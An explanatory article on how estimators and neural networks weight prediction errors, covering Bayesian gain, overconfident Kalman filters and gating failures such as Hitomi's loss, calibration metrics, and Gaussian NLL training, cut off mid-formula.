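# How machine learning systems weight prediction errors, and why overconfident models underweight new evidence

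## Prediction errors, confidence and the size of an update

Many machine learning systems work by predicting and then correcting. A navigation computer predicts a vehicle's position and compares it with a satellite fix, and a neural network in training predicts an image's label and compares it with the one a person assigned. The difference between the observation and the prediction is the prediction error. The system has to convert this error into an update of a particular size, either to a current estimate or to the network's internal parameters.

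The right size for an update depends on how noisy the observation is and how uncertain the model's prediction is. If the observation is noisy, much of the error is probably noise, and the system should mostly leave its estimate alone. If the model is poor, much of the error is new information, and the system should update more. A system that underestimates its model's error will therefore update too little after each observation. Updating less than a correct calculation would is called underweighting, and updating more is called overreaction. In this field, "belief" means only a stored estimate or probability with some uncertainty attached, and doesn't imply a mind.

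### Updating a single number

Suppose a system tracking a room's temperature estimates it at 20 degrees, with a variance of 1. Variance is the average squared error, so the estimate is typically off by about one degree. A thermometer then reads 26, and its noise has a variance of 4, a typical error of two degrees.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, combines the two. The prior is the probability distribution over temperatures before the reading. The likelihood gives, for each possible temperature, how probable a reading of 26 would be if that temperature were the true one. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior, the distribution after the reading. When the prior and the noise both follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, the posterior does too, and its centre comes from one line of arithmetic:

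new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate)

K = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

The gain, K, is the fraction of the prediction error that is added to the estimate. Here it is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The error is 6 degrees, so the estimate moves by 1.2 degrees, to 21.2 degrees.

The same result is the average of the prior mean and the reading, weighted by precision, which is one divided by the variance. The prior has precision 1 and the reading has precision 0.25, so the average is (1 × 20 + 0.25 × 26)/1.25 = 21.2. The gain is the reading's share of the total precision. The new estimate's precision is the total, 1.25, so its variance is 0.8.

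All of this assumes that the system has estimated its own variance correctly. Suppose that estimates like this one are typically off by about four degrees, a variance of 16. The gain should then have been 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8, and the new estimate 24.8. The system moved its estimate by 1.2 degrees when the evidence warranted 4.8. Its internal model is overconfident, meaning that the uncertainty it assumes in its predictions is smaller than their actual error.

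Overconfidence also makes the next update too small. The first update makes the system more confident, lowering its recorded variance to 0.8, but the actual error variance is 0.8² × 16 + 0.2² × 4 = 10.4. If the temperature stays constant, the system will give the second reading a gain of 0.8/4.8, or about 0.17, when the gain should be about 0.72.

A surprising reading does not raise the gain either, because K depends only on the two variances. A reading of 60 would get the same gain of 0.2 as a reading of 26. Under the system's own assumptions, a reading of 26 lies 2.7 standard deviations from the forecast, compared with only 1.3 under the correct variance. A gap of 2.7 should raise doubts about those assumptions, but the plain update does not take it into account when setting the gain.

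The table sets out both directions of the mistake, with the noise variance at 4 throughout.

| Assumed variance of the belief | True variance | Gain used | Correct gain | Actual error variance after the update | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10.4 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

In the third row, the belief was good and the system overreacted. Its error variance rose from 1 to 2.6, so it would have done better to ignore the thermometer. Overrating the instrument can produce the same gain. If a system assumes a noise variance of 0.25 when the true value is 4, a belief of variance 1 again gets a gain of 0.8. Overconfidence therefore lowers the gain when it is in the forecast and raises the gain when it is in the observation.

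### Where the idea came from

Inverse-variance weighting, the rule that gave 21.2 above, is about two centuries old. In *On the determination of the precision of observations*, Gauss described the scatter of astronomical measurements with a constant h, which he treated as the measure of their precision. In modern notation h is 1/(√2 σ), where σ is the standard deviation, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes, so h² is half of what statisticians now call precision, 1/σ². According to the history *C. F. Gauss and geodetic observations* (1994), Gauss published a rule in 1809 for a mean in which each observation counts in proportion to the square of its precision, h², which is equivalent to weighting by inverse variance.

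Gauss also pointed out that the method of least squares gives the most likely values without any knowledge of h. Similarly, the gain K depends only on the ratio of the two variances, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Gauss still thought h worth knowing, and showed how to compute it from observers' recorded errors. His preferred formula gave a probable error (the size that half of all errors exceed) of 1.024 seconds of arc for 48 observations of the Pole Star by the astronomer Friedrich Bessel. An overconfident system lacks this check of its assumed precision against recorded errors.

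Correcting a running estimate, rather than averaging a batch of measurements, came into wide use much later. *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (Kalman, 1960) gave a recursive method, now called the Kalman filter, that applies the gain to many linked quantities at once as they change over time. NASA's *Theory and Application of Kalman Filtering* presented it to engineers as a unified extension of Gauss's least squares and several later methods. The first publicly known application was at NASA's Ames Research Center in the early 1960s, according to *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool* (McGee and Schmidt, 1985). Engineers call the prediction error the innovation. *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter* (Welch and Bishop, 1995) shows that the gain goes to zero as the assumed variance of the forecast goes to zero, and at that limit new measurements have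 no effect on the estimate.

Neuroscientists adopted the same rule and call it precision weighting. It belongs to a family of theories, often called predictive processing, in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from the errors. In *Uncertainty-modulated prediction errors in cortical microcircuits*, Wilmes, Petrovici and colleagues derive two versions of the rule. For perception, the best estimate is the average of the expectation and the sensory signal, each weighted by its inverse variance, as with the thermometer. For learning, the change in a stored prediction should be proportional to the error divided by the variance of the signal. They also propose a circuit of cortical neurons that could do this division. The circuit works in simulation, but nobody has yet compared it directly with recordings.

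Wilmes and colleagues use the example of a late bus. Someone who expects buses to be unreliable learns little from one more delay, while someone used to punctual buses may conclude that the timetable has changed. Unlike in the thermometer case, the more confident person learns more here, because the confidence is about something different. Believing that buses are punctual means assuming little noise around the timetable, which raises the gain, whereas being sure of the timetable itself means assuming a small prior variance, which lowers it. Researchers call uncertainty from noise in the data aleatoric, and uncertainty from what the model has not learned, which the prior variance represents, epistemic. Wilmes and colleagues add that frequent changes in the environment should raise the learning rate, because they make the stored prediction less certain.

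### How many observations a belief is worth

Variances are awkward to compare across systems, and many systems don't provide one. A more convenient measure is the belief weight, the number of new observations that a belief is worth. The higher it is, the less new evidence moves the belief. In the thermometer example, the noise variance is four times the prior variance, so the belief counts for as much as four readings and the new reading gets one-fifth of the total weight, K = 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. With a prior variance of 16, the belief is worth a quarter of a reading, and K = 1/(0.25 + 1) = 0.8.

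Coin tosses make the point with no variances at all. Take a coin of unknown bias, and start from a uniform prior, on which every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses gives 2/4, or 0.5. Twenty heads in forty gives 21/42, also 0.5. Now toss the coin once more and let it land heads. The first belief moves to 3/5, or 0.6, and the second to 22/43, or about 0.512. Both started from the same prediction and met the same error of 0.5, but the gain was 1/5 in one case and 1/43 in the other. (The denominators count the old tosses, the new one, and two imaginary tosses that the uniform prior contributes.)

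The comparison comes from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, who separate a belief's content, what it predicts now, from its weight. They also give a way to measure the weight of a belief in a system that never reports one. The experimenter first sets up several beliefs with different proportions of heads, then adds the same number m of new tosses, with different proportions of heads among those. A regression (a fitted straight-line relation) shows how strongly the final prediction follows the old proportion, a slope called a, and how strongly it follows the new one, a slope called S. The belief weight is

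w = m × a/S

A correct Bayesian calculation with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones has a = 64/82 and S = 16/82. The ratio is 4, and 16 × 4 gives the original 64. Because w is a ratio, it stays the same for a system that squeezes all its probabilities toward 0.5, which shrinks both slopes by the same factor and would distort a simpler test. The definition suits cases like the coin, where evidence comes in equal units. When the evidence is a paragraph of text, it is harder to say what counts as one observation.

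Kwisthout (2017) derives the shrinking weight differently in *Prediction error weighting*. He represents a belief about a yes-or-no event by two counts, one for each outcome. The raw error is the information-theoretic distance between the prediction and what happened, and the weighted error is the distance between the whole belief before and after one count goes up. The weight is the weighted error divided by the raw error. It is largest when both counts are 1 and falls toward zero as they grow. For the two coins, the raw error is the same, ln 2 or about 0.69, but the weight is about 0.16 after two tosses and 0.017 after forty.

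A low gain is therefore not a fault in itself, since a belief based on forty tosses should change little after one more. A system underweights new evidence when it gives its existing belief more weight than the evidence behind that belief justifies, for example when it has seen two tosses but responds to the third as if it had seen forty.

### Output calibration and what it leaves out

Most work on overconfidence in machine learning measures output calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of a network that makes 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8. If the network is calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct. Formally, a network is calibrated if, for every p, the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct with probability p.

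Nobody can check that condition exactly with finite data, since a network may give thousands of slightly different confidences. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (number in bin / total number) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

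Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.9 and 80% of them are correct, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 0.6 and 60% are correct. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that a person who acts on calibrated forecasts suffers, on average, the losses that the forecasts imply. The survey also notes that two calibrated forecasters can disagree about the same day, with one putting the chance of rain at 60% and the other at 30%. They may be using different evidence, or using the same evidence to different degrees.

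Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, points out that a predictor which ignores its observation entirely, and always gives the overall frequency of each outcome, is perfectly calibrated. For example, in a town where the barometer is low on half the days and high on the other half, it might rain on 50% of the low days and 10% of the high days, which is 30% of days overall. A forecaster who gives 50% on low days and 10% on high days is calibrated, but so is one who never looks at the barometer and gives 30% every day, even though that forecaster's gain on the barometer is zero. The failure shows up only if someone checks the low days separately and finds rain on half of them instead of the forecast 30%.

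*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that a forecaster who ignores the evidence and always predicts the base rate can achieve a lower expected calibration error than one who reports the true probabilities. This can happen in finite samples because a forecaster who gives many different probabilities has few outcomes at each one, so chance gaps appear between the forecasts and the observed frequencies. The constant forecaster has only one such gap, which shrinks as data accumulate. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) gives the converse example of a forecaster who is nearly always right about rain but whose forecasts close to 50% are slightly off. This forecaster is miscalibrated but still serves every possible decision-maker at least as well as the calibrated base rate does.

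Poor calibration does not show that a forecaster weights evidence wrongly, either. Suppose a newcomer to the same town wrongly assumes that it rains on half of all days but knows exactly how much a low barometer should raise the odds. When the barometer is low, the newcomer will forecast a 70% chance of rain when the true chance is 50%. The error comes entirely from the assumed base rate, because the update is the right size.

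In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 gave supported hypotheses a higher probability than unsupported ones about three times in four, yet their probabilities scored no better overall than the base rate. The study measured the size of belief updates separately by plotting changes in the models' odds against the strength of the evidence, where a slope of 1 means an update is the right size. In *BASIL* (2025), a study of models' tendency to agree with their users, calibrating only the models' prior probabilities widened the gap between their stated posteriors and the ones that Bayes' rule requires. The gap narrowed when the researchers rescaled the posteriors to match. A remedy that adjusts stated probabilities, such as the temperature scaling that Guo and colleagues recommend, therefore needs a separate test of how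 much the model updates on new evidence.

### Three places where the weighting arises

An engineer can read a Kalman filter's gain from a single line of code, but a learning system's response to evidence depends on decisions made at different times.

Prediction errors first affect a model during training, when they change its parameters. The loss function scores each error and determines how strongly it influences that change. Under the learning rule that Wilmes and colleagues derive, an error counts a quarter as much if the assumed noise variance is 4 instead of 1. Regularisation, a term or procedure that keeps the model near a preferred solution, counteracts the influence of the errors.

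During inference, the system's parameters stay fixed, and it forms an estimate from inputs such as a sensor reading or a document in a prompt. In a language model, this may involve a knowledge conflict, where information in the prompt disagrees with what the model learned in training. The model's gain is implicit, so researchers can find it only by adding evidence and measuring how much the answer changes.

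The last is updating after release, when operators retrain a model on new data, edit particular facts in it, or reset the variances in a filter. Welch and Bishop note that engineers can usually measure a sensor's noise beforehand, but have more trouble with the uncertainty of the process model because they cannot observe the process directly. Li and colleagues cite 2025 work by Slocum and others, which found that how deeply a language model holds an implanted fact depends on whether the fact arrived by prompting, editing or fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples).

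## State estimators that trust their own forecasts too much

A state estimator repeats the kind of update in the thermometer example each time a measurement arrives, tracking quantities that change over time, such as a vehicle's position and speed. In the best-known type, the Kalman filter, engineers choose the assumed variances explicitly, so they can calculate how much an overconfident filter underweights its measurements and how far its reported uncertainty is from its actual error.

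### One cycle of the filter

The temperature of the room may drift between readings. Suppose the drift from one reading to the next averages zero and has variance q, the process noise. The variance of the thermometer's error is r, the measurement noise, and the variance of the filter's current estimate is P. Each cycle of the filter has five steps.

1. Predict the next temperature. Because the drift averages zero, the forecast equals the last estimate, but its variance rises to P⁻ = P + q.
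2. Compare the new reading with the forecast. The difference is the prediction error.
3. Compute the gain as before, K = P⁻/(P⁻ + r).
4. Update the estimate by adding K times the prediction error to the forecast.
5. Shrink the variance to P = (1 − K)P⁻, because the reading has supplied information.

After the reading of 26 degrees, the estimate was 21.2 with a variance of 0.8. If q is 0.2, the next forecast has a variance of 1, and the gain is again 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. A reading of 23.2 is 2 degrees above the forecast, so the estimate rises by 0.4 to 21.6, and the variance falls back to 0.8. The filter has reached its steady state, and its gain will stay at 0.2 because the drift adds as much variance as each reading removes.

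Practical filters track several quantities at once. The estimate x becomes a list of numbers and P becomes a covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each number and the covariance of each pair. The same steps then read:

P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

K = P⁻Hᵀ (H P⁻Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

x = x⁻ + K (y − H x⁻)

P = (I − K H) P⁻

F describes how the quantities change from one step to the next, so the forecast x⁻ is F times the last estimate. H gives the combination of those quantities that the sensor measures, y is the measurement, I is the identity matrix, and Q and R are the matrix versions of q and r. The covariances allow the filter to correct quantities that no sensor measures. If a car is repeatedly measured ahead of its forecast position, its estimated speed is probably too low, and the filter raises its estimates of both position and speed.

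As with the thermometer, neither the gain nor the variance depends on the prediction error. Engineers can therefore compute a linear filter's gains in advance and store them in a table, as Carpenter and D'Souza (2025) note in the NASA handbook *Navigation Filter Best Practices*. For a given schedule of measurements, the filter would report the same confidence no matter how accurate its forecasts turned out to be.

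### A filter that assumes too little change

The cost of a wrong variance is easiest to see in a random walk, a quantity that moves by a random amount at each step, like the drifting temperature. In the steady state, the gain equation implies that the variance after an update is P = K r. The next forecast then has variance K r + q. Putting that back into the gain equation gives

K² + (q/r)K − q/r = 0

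and the positive solution is

K = 2/(1 + √(1 + 4r/q))

*Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) derives the same quadratic.

If the true values are q = r = 1, the correct gain is 2/(1 + √5) ≈ 0.618. A filter that assumes q = 0.01 has a gain of 2/(1 + √401) ≈ 0.095. It gives its forecast as much weight as 9.5 readings, when the correct weight is about 0.6 of a reading.

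If the quantity suddenly jumps by 10 units, and we ignore noise and any later movement, each update removes a fraction K of the remaining error. The error after n readings is therefore 10 × (1 − K)ⁿ. After ten readings, the overconfident filter is still off by 10 × 0.905¹⁰, or about 3.7 units, while a filter with the correct gain is off by 10 × 0.382¹⁰, or less than 0.001. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) shows that a steady filter of this kind is equivalent to an exponentially weighted average of past readings, with a time constant of −1/ln(1 − K) steps. That is about 10 steps for the overconfident filter and about 1 step for the correct one.

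The filter's error is also larger when nothing unusual happens. Let V be the actual error variance after an update. Before the next update, the random walk adds the true q to it. The update then keeps a fraction 1 − K of that error and adds a fraction K of the sensor's error, so in the steady state

V = (1 − K)²(V + q) + K² r

V = ((1 − K)² q + K² r) / (K(2 − K))

With K = 0.095 and the true q and r, the filter's actual error variance is 0.828/0.181, or about 4.57. The filter computes this variance as K r, or about 0.095. The actual variance is 48 times the computed one and more than four times that of the raw readings.

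The table compares four filters tracking the same random walk, whose true q and r are both 1.

| Assumed q | Assumed r | Gain | Reported error variance | Actual error variance | Error left ten steps after a jump of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 4.57 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.095 | 9.5 | 4.57 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.981 | under 0.0001 |

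The filter with r = 100 underweights its readings as badly as the one with q = 0.01, but its error estimate is too high because r overstates the sensor's noise. A low gain alone therefore does not prove that a filter is overconfident about its forecasts.

The filter in the last row overreacts, but this does little harm because a filter with a gain close to 1 nearly copies the latest reading, so its error variance stays near the sensor's own. As the gain falls toward zero, the error variance can grow without limit. It rises to about 50 if the assumed q falls to 0.0001. Overreaction matters more when the quantity changes slowly. If the true q is 0.01 and the filter assumes 1, its error variance is 0.45, compared with 0.095 for a filter that assumes the correct q.

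A short trial can miss the problem because the gain starts high and falls gradually. A filter that starts with no information gives its first reading a gain of 1. If it assumes q = 0.01, its next two gains are 0.50 and 0.34, and its tenth is still 0.13. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* notes that the gain approaches its steady state most slowly when q is small, so the most overconfident filters take longest to reach their final gain.

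### Divergence

In the example above, the error is large but stops growing. If the filter assumes q = 0, meaning that the quantity never changes, the error grows without limit. The filter then averages all its readings, and its gain after n of them is 1/n. After 100 readings, its calculated error variance is 0.01, but the actual error variance is about 33 and grows by about 0.33 with each new reading. Engineers call this divergence, which means that the actual error grows far beyond the calculated variance and the gain is too small for new measurements to correct the estimate.

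Carpenter and D'Souza advise against assuming q = 0 in navigation filters that run continuously, even for a quantity that seems constant, such as an instrument's bias, because its variance tends to zero as measurements accumulate. They prefer models in which the bias keeps changing a little.

A filter can also become overconfident when its q and r are both right. The equations above assume that the measurement is a linear function of the tracked quantities, but a distance, for example, is not a linear function of position. The extended Kalman filter, the usual choice for such problems, replaces the curve with a straight line through the current estimate. (Ensemble Kalman filters, which estimate the forecast variance from the spread of many simulations, can understate it for other reasons.)

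Zanetti, DeMars and Bishop (2009), in *On Underweighting Lidar Measurements*, considered one spacecraft approaching another. A lidar, which measures distance with a laser, switches on at a range of 1 kilometre, with a typical error of 0.1 metres. The relative position is uncertain by about 22 metres along each axis. A sideways displacement of 22 metres lengthens the distance by about 0.25 metres, which is more than the lidar's typical error, but the filter's straight-line approximation ignores it. After one measurement, the extended Kalman filter computes a variance of about 0.01 square metres along the line between the spacecraft. Including the curvature makes it about 0.26. (The paper prints 1.008, but its formula gives 0.26.) The filter is already overconfident, so it will give later measurements too little weight.

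The engineer Bill Lear developed NASA's remedy for the Space Shuttle in the early 1970s. It deliberately reduced the gain while the position was still very uncertain. When the uncertainty exceeded 1,000 metres, the Shuttle's filter multiplied the forecast variance in the denominator of the gain by 1.2. With a very precise sensor, this lowers the gain from nearly 1 to about 0.83 and leaves about a sixth of the forecast variance after the update instead of almost none, so later measurements keep more influence. NASA engineers call this technique underweighting, although its purpose is to prevent the filter from underweighting later measurements.

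### Gating: from a low gain to none

Navigation filters often check each reading before using it, in case a sensor has failed. The check, known as gating, or editing at NASA, compares the prediction error with the typical size that the filter expects. For a single measurement, the filter discards the reading if

(prediction error)² / (P⁻ + r)

exceeds a set threshold. A threshold of 25, for example, rejects anything more than five standard deviations from the forecast. With several measurements, the filter uses the corresponding matrix expression and takes its threshold from the chi-squared distribution, the distribution that the expression would follow if the filter's assumptions held.

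An extended Kalman filter can use gating to discard readings that fall too far from its forecast. Carpenter and D'Souza consider this essential, because a very large correction would take the estimate outside the region where the straight-line approximation holds. But the width of the gate depends on the filter's own forecast variance. An overconfident filter has a gate that is too narrow, so it discards the readings that would reveal its error, giving them zero gain.

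In the random walk, this can last for hundreds of steps. With a gate of five standard deviations, the filter set to q = 0.01 rejects any reading more than about 5.3 units from its forecast, so it discards the first reading after a jump of 10. Without an update, its variance grows by only 0.01 per step. Leaving aside noise and further movement, it would reject about 290 readings in a row before the gate became wide enough. The filter with the correct q would reject two readings and accept the third with a gain of 0.78. In practice, the quantity would also typically drift about 17 units over 290 steps, which could bring it back inside the gate or take it further away.

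Zanetti and colleagues found this failure in 100 simulated approaches. At 50 metres, the lidar lost its target for four minutes. When it found the target again, the filter's reported uncertainty fell faster than its actual error, and the filter discarded the next measurement because it was more than five predicted standard deviations from the forecast. They thought that accepting every measurement would probably have caused the filter to diverge completely. Rejecting readings at least lets the filter's variance grow, which eventually widens the gate. When they reduced the gain as described above, the filter settled again once the lidar returned.

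NASA's handbook recommends letting operators force a filter to accept a particular type of measurement even when the gate would reject it. It also recommends a command that resets the variance but keeps the estimate, for use when a filter starts rejecting good readings because its variance is too small. Carefully tuned filters have a good record. According to Carpenter and D'Souza, nobody has ever attributed a failure to an extended Kalman filter in NASA's Gemini, Apollo and Shuttle missions or its many robotic ones.

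### The loss of Hitomi

In March 2016 the Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) lost Hitomi, an X-ray astronomy satellite it had launched five weeks earlier. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) describes how the satellite's software rejected correct star-tracker readings in favour of a wrong internal estimate.

The Hitomi satellite used two instruments to work out its orientation. An inertial unit measured how fast the satellite was turning, and software added up these rates to get an angle. Small errors in the rates build up over time, so a Kalman filter estimated the unit's bias by comparing the angle with readings from a star tracker, a camera that finds orientation from the positions of stars.

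On 26 March the satellite turned towards a new target. The star tracker began working again at about 04:10 Japanese time, after the Earth had blocked its view. The filter restarted with a high gain so that observations could resume quickly, but this produced a large, false estimate of the bias. This had also happened after earlier manoeuvres, but further star-tracker readings had soon corrected the estimate. This time the tracker dropped out again, and the bias estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour.

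At that rate, the calculated orientation would be wrong by a degree in less than three minutes. When the tracker recovered, its readings differed from the internal estimate by more than one degree, the limit beyond which the software discarded them. The satellite was still, but the control system calculated that it was turning and used its reaction wheels (spinning wheels that rotate the satellite in the opposite direction) to stop the supposed motion, which set the satellite turning at about 22 degrees per hour. The software kept rejecting the tracker's correct readings. JAXA had no telemetry for the minutes when the false estimate arose and reconstructed them by simulation, but it lists the later rejections as fact.

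The one-degree limit was fixed, whereas the gate in Zanetti and colleagues' filter widened as the variance grew. The false rate kept increasing the disagreement, so waiting could not solve the problem. The designers set the limit because star trackers sometimes give noisy readings, the inertial unit was fairly accurate on its own, and they expected ground controllers to deal with any exceptions. They also chose not to use the satellite's separate Sun sensor to detect a wrong orientation, because its field of view was so narrow that it might have interrupted observations unnecessarily.

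The rejected readings were only one cause of the satellite's destruction. A rotation of 22 degrees per hour is slow, taking more than 16 hours for a full turn. But the wheels were approaching the limit of the momentum they could store, so the satellite switched to its thrusters. An operator had earlier entered thruster settings with the wrong sign, and nobody had checked them in the simulator. According to JAXA's simulations, the thrusters sped up the rotation until the solar panels broke off. The filter had first given a few readings too much weight, so the original error was not a case of low gain. The gate then prevented any other readings from correcting the result.

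### Filters that learn their gain

Because q and r are hard to choose by hand, researchers have trained neural networks to do part of the filter's work. Kim, Cao and colleagues (2026) review several designs in *Schur-Neural KF*. KalmanNet uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to learn the gain directly from recorded examples. KalmanFormer learns the gain with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. A-KIT instead adjusts the process noise while the filter runs and computes the gain with the usual formula.

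Learning the gain directly can improve the estimates but leave the reported variance wrong. The shortcut P = (1 − K)P⁻ holds only for the gain that the filter's own variances imply. For any other gain, engineers use Joseph's formula:

P = (1 − K)² P⁻ + K² r

Joseph's formula gives the correct variance for any gain, provided that P⁻ and r are correct. Suppose that a filter calculates P⁻ = 1 and r = 1, but its forecasts actually have an error variance of 4. A network could learn the correct gain, 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, from training examples. Joseph's formula would then report a variance of 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68, when the actual value is 0.8. The gate would be further off, because the filter would expect prediction errors with a variance of 2 when the actual variance is 5. The filter would therefore discard too many good readings, even with the right gain.

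Kim and colleagues give a more extreme example. If the network produces a gain above 1 or below 0, Joseph's formula can give a variance larger than the forecast's. With P⁻ = r = 1 and a gain of 1.2, the reported variance rises from 1 to 1.48, as though the measurement had removed information.

Their own design, the Schur-Neural KF, leaves the prediction step of an extended Kalman filter unchanged and learns two corrections to the update. One adjusts C, the covariance between the tracked quantities and the measurement. The other adjusts L, whose square is the measurement noise. In the case of a single quantity, the filter then computes everything else from these:

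S = C²/P⁻ + L²

K = C/S

P = P⁻ − C²/S

S is the predicted variance of the prediction error. With no corrections, C equals P⁻ and L² equals r, so the filter is the ordinary one. If the network raises C from 1 to 2 while P⁻ and L² stay at 1, S rises from 2 to 5 and the gain is 0.4. If S had stayed at 2, the correlation between the tracked quantity and the measurement would have been 2/√2, or about 1.41, which is impossible because correlations cannot exceed 1. The term C²/P⁻ prevents this. (The name comes from the Schur complement, the matrix expression that guarantees the same thing for many quantities.) Kim and colleagues prove that a measurement can never increase the reported variance in their filter. They also prove that the filter's correction to its forecast, measured in standard deviations of the forecast, is never larger than the prediction error, measured in its own predicted standard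 deviations.

The researchers compared the filter with three others: the same network without the C²/P⁻ correction to S, a network that adjusts the gain directly, and an extended Kalman filter with its forecast variance multiplied by a constant tuned on separate data. In the first test, two radars tracked a turning vehicle, with measurements available at a quarter of the steps on average. In the second, a simulated unicycle measured its distance and direction to three beacons. The researchers added large errors to the direction readings at about 10% of the steps after the first five, and each filter had to gate them out.

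| Filter | Radar error, 700 training paths | Radar error, 30 training paths | Training runs completed, 30 paths | Good readings rejected, unicycle | Faulty readings rejected, unicycle | Error with gating, unicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schur-Neural KF | 1.701 | 1.873 | 100 of 100 | 2.5% | 93.7% | 0.210 |
| Same network, S not corrected | 1.691 | 1.908 | 48 of 100 | 6.8% | 69.2% | 0.252 |
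| Learned gain correction | 1.771 | 1.909 | 61 of 100 | 8.3% | 81.4% | 0.280 |
| Tuned extended Kalman filter | 1.905 | 1.904 | not trained | 3.8% | 83.9% | 0.223 |

With plenty of training data, all three networks beat the tuned filter on the radar problem, and the version without the corrected S did slightly better than the other two. The Schur-Neural KF's advantage there was that all its training runs finished, while many of the other networks' runs failed numerically. With only 30 training paths, its error was less than 2% below the tuned filter's. Gating made a bigger difference on the unicycle problem, where the other two networks did worse than the tuned filter, rejecting more good readings and missing more faulty ones.

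However, these experiments did not test an overconfident filter. Every filter had the correct process noise and measurement noise, and the researchers hid only a correlation between the two. For the unicycle filters, the squared prediction errors divided by the predicted variances should have averaged 2 in the directions this correlation affected. The three comparison filters averaged between 1.33 and 1.49, so they predicted larger errors than they made. The Schur-Neural KF averaged 1.945, so it mainly corrected predicted variances that were too large.

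Its equations do not guarantee an accurate variance when the forecast variance is too small. In the earlier example, where P⁻ is 1 but should be 4, the network could reach the correct gain of 0.8 with C = 1 and L² = 0.25. It would then compute a variance of 0.2, when the actual value is 0.8. Training scored only the error in the estimates, so it would not penalise the wrong variance for that update. The computed variance also can never exceed the forecast variance, so if the forecast variance is far too small, the filter may be unable to produce the correct value.

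## Training losses and the weight each error receives

A neural network learns from its errors through a loss function, a formula that scores its outputs. For each batch of examples, the training software calculates the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as an output changes. It then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss. Examples with larger gradients change the network more.

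The simplest loss for a network that predicts a number μ, when the observation is y, is half the squared error, ½(y − μ)². Its gradient is the same size as the error, so an error of 2 changes the network twice as much as an error of 1. The gradient sets the size of one small step, whereas a filter's gain sets the share of the error that an update removes. Many small steps on the same example can remove the whole error. But all the examples share the same parameters, so an example with a very small gradient may have almost no effect on the final network.

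### Networks that predict a mean and a variance

Squared error treats every observation as equally noisy. To drop that assumption, a network can output two numbers for each input, a mean μ and a variance σ², as Nix and Weigend proposed in 1994. If the observations follow a Gaussian curve around the mean, the probability density of an observation y is

exp(−(y − μ)²/(2σ²)) / √(2πσ²)

Training should make the observed data as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm turns a product of many densities into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into a quantity to minimise. Leaving out a constant, the result is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

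NLL = ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

A larger variance reduces the penalty for an error, but it also raises the first term, so the network can't excuse every error by claiming to be unsure. Differentiating shows how hard one example pushes on each output:

push on μ = (y − μ)/σ²

push on σ² = ((y − μ)² − σ²)/(2σ⁴)

Each error is divided by σ², so an error of 2 counts as 2 when σ is 1 but as 2/16, or 0.125, when σ is 4. The gradient with respect to the variance is zero when σ² equals the squared error, so the network learns to output the typical squared error for each kind of input.

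This is Gauss's inverse-variance weighting applied to training, and it is appropriate where the data are noisy. But the predicted variance increases with errors from any source, including those the network makes because it hasn't yet learned the pattern, so the loss treats epistemic uncertainty as if it were aleatoric.

### Badly fitted points lose their influence

If the predicted variance has converged to the squared error for every example, the size of the gradient on the predicted mean is the error divided by its square, or 1/error. An error of 2 produces a gradient of 0.5, while an error of 0.1 produces one of 10. The network improves where it is already accurate, which lowers its variance there and increases the imbalance.

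*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) showed this with a sine curve, y = 0.4 sin(2πx), plus noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01. With squared error, a network reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian NLL, it still fit part of the curve badly after 10 million updates.

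The network first fitted roughly the best straight line through the wave and raised its predicted variance to match the errors. Errors above and below the line balanced, so they did little to bend it. Once the network began to fit one end of the curve, the variance shrank and the gradients grew there. This had the same effect as sampling training examples unequally, with each point in the badly fitted region having a probability of about 10⁻⁵ of being drawn next, compared with 10⁻³ under equal weighting. Training stalled before reaching the true curve, even though that curve has the lowest loss.

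Training with negative log-likelihood (NLL) may neglect the examples that matter most. When Seitzer and colleagues used NLL to train a network to predict how a sliding object would move, the network assigned a high variance to some examples, which largely removed their influence on training. Those examples involved non-trivial physical interactions and were the most important to predict.

Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by a power of its own variance:

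β-NLL = sg[σ^(2β)] × (½ ln σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²))

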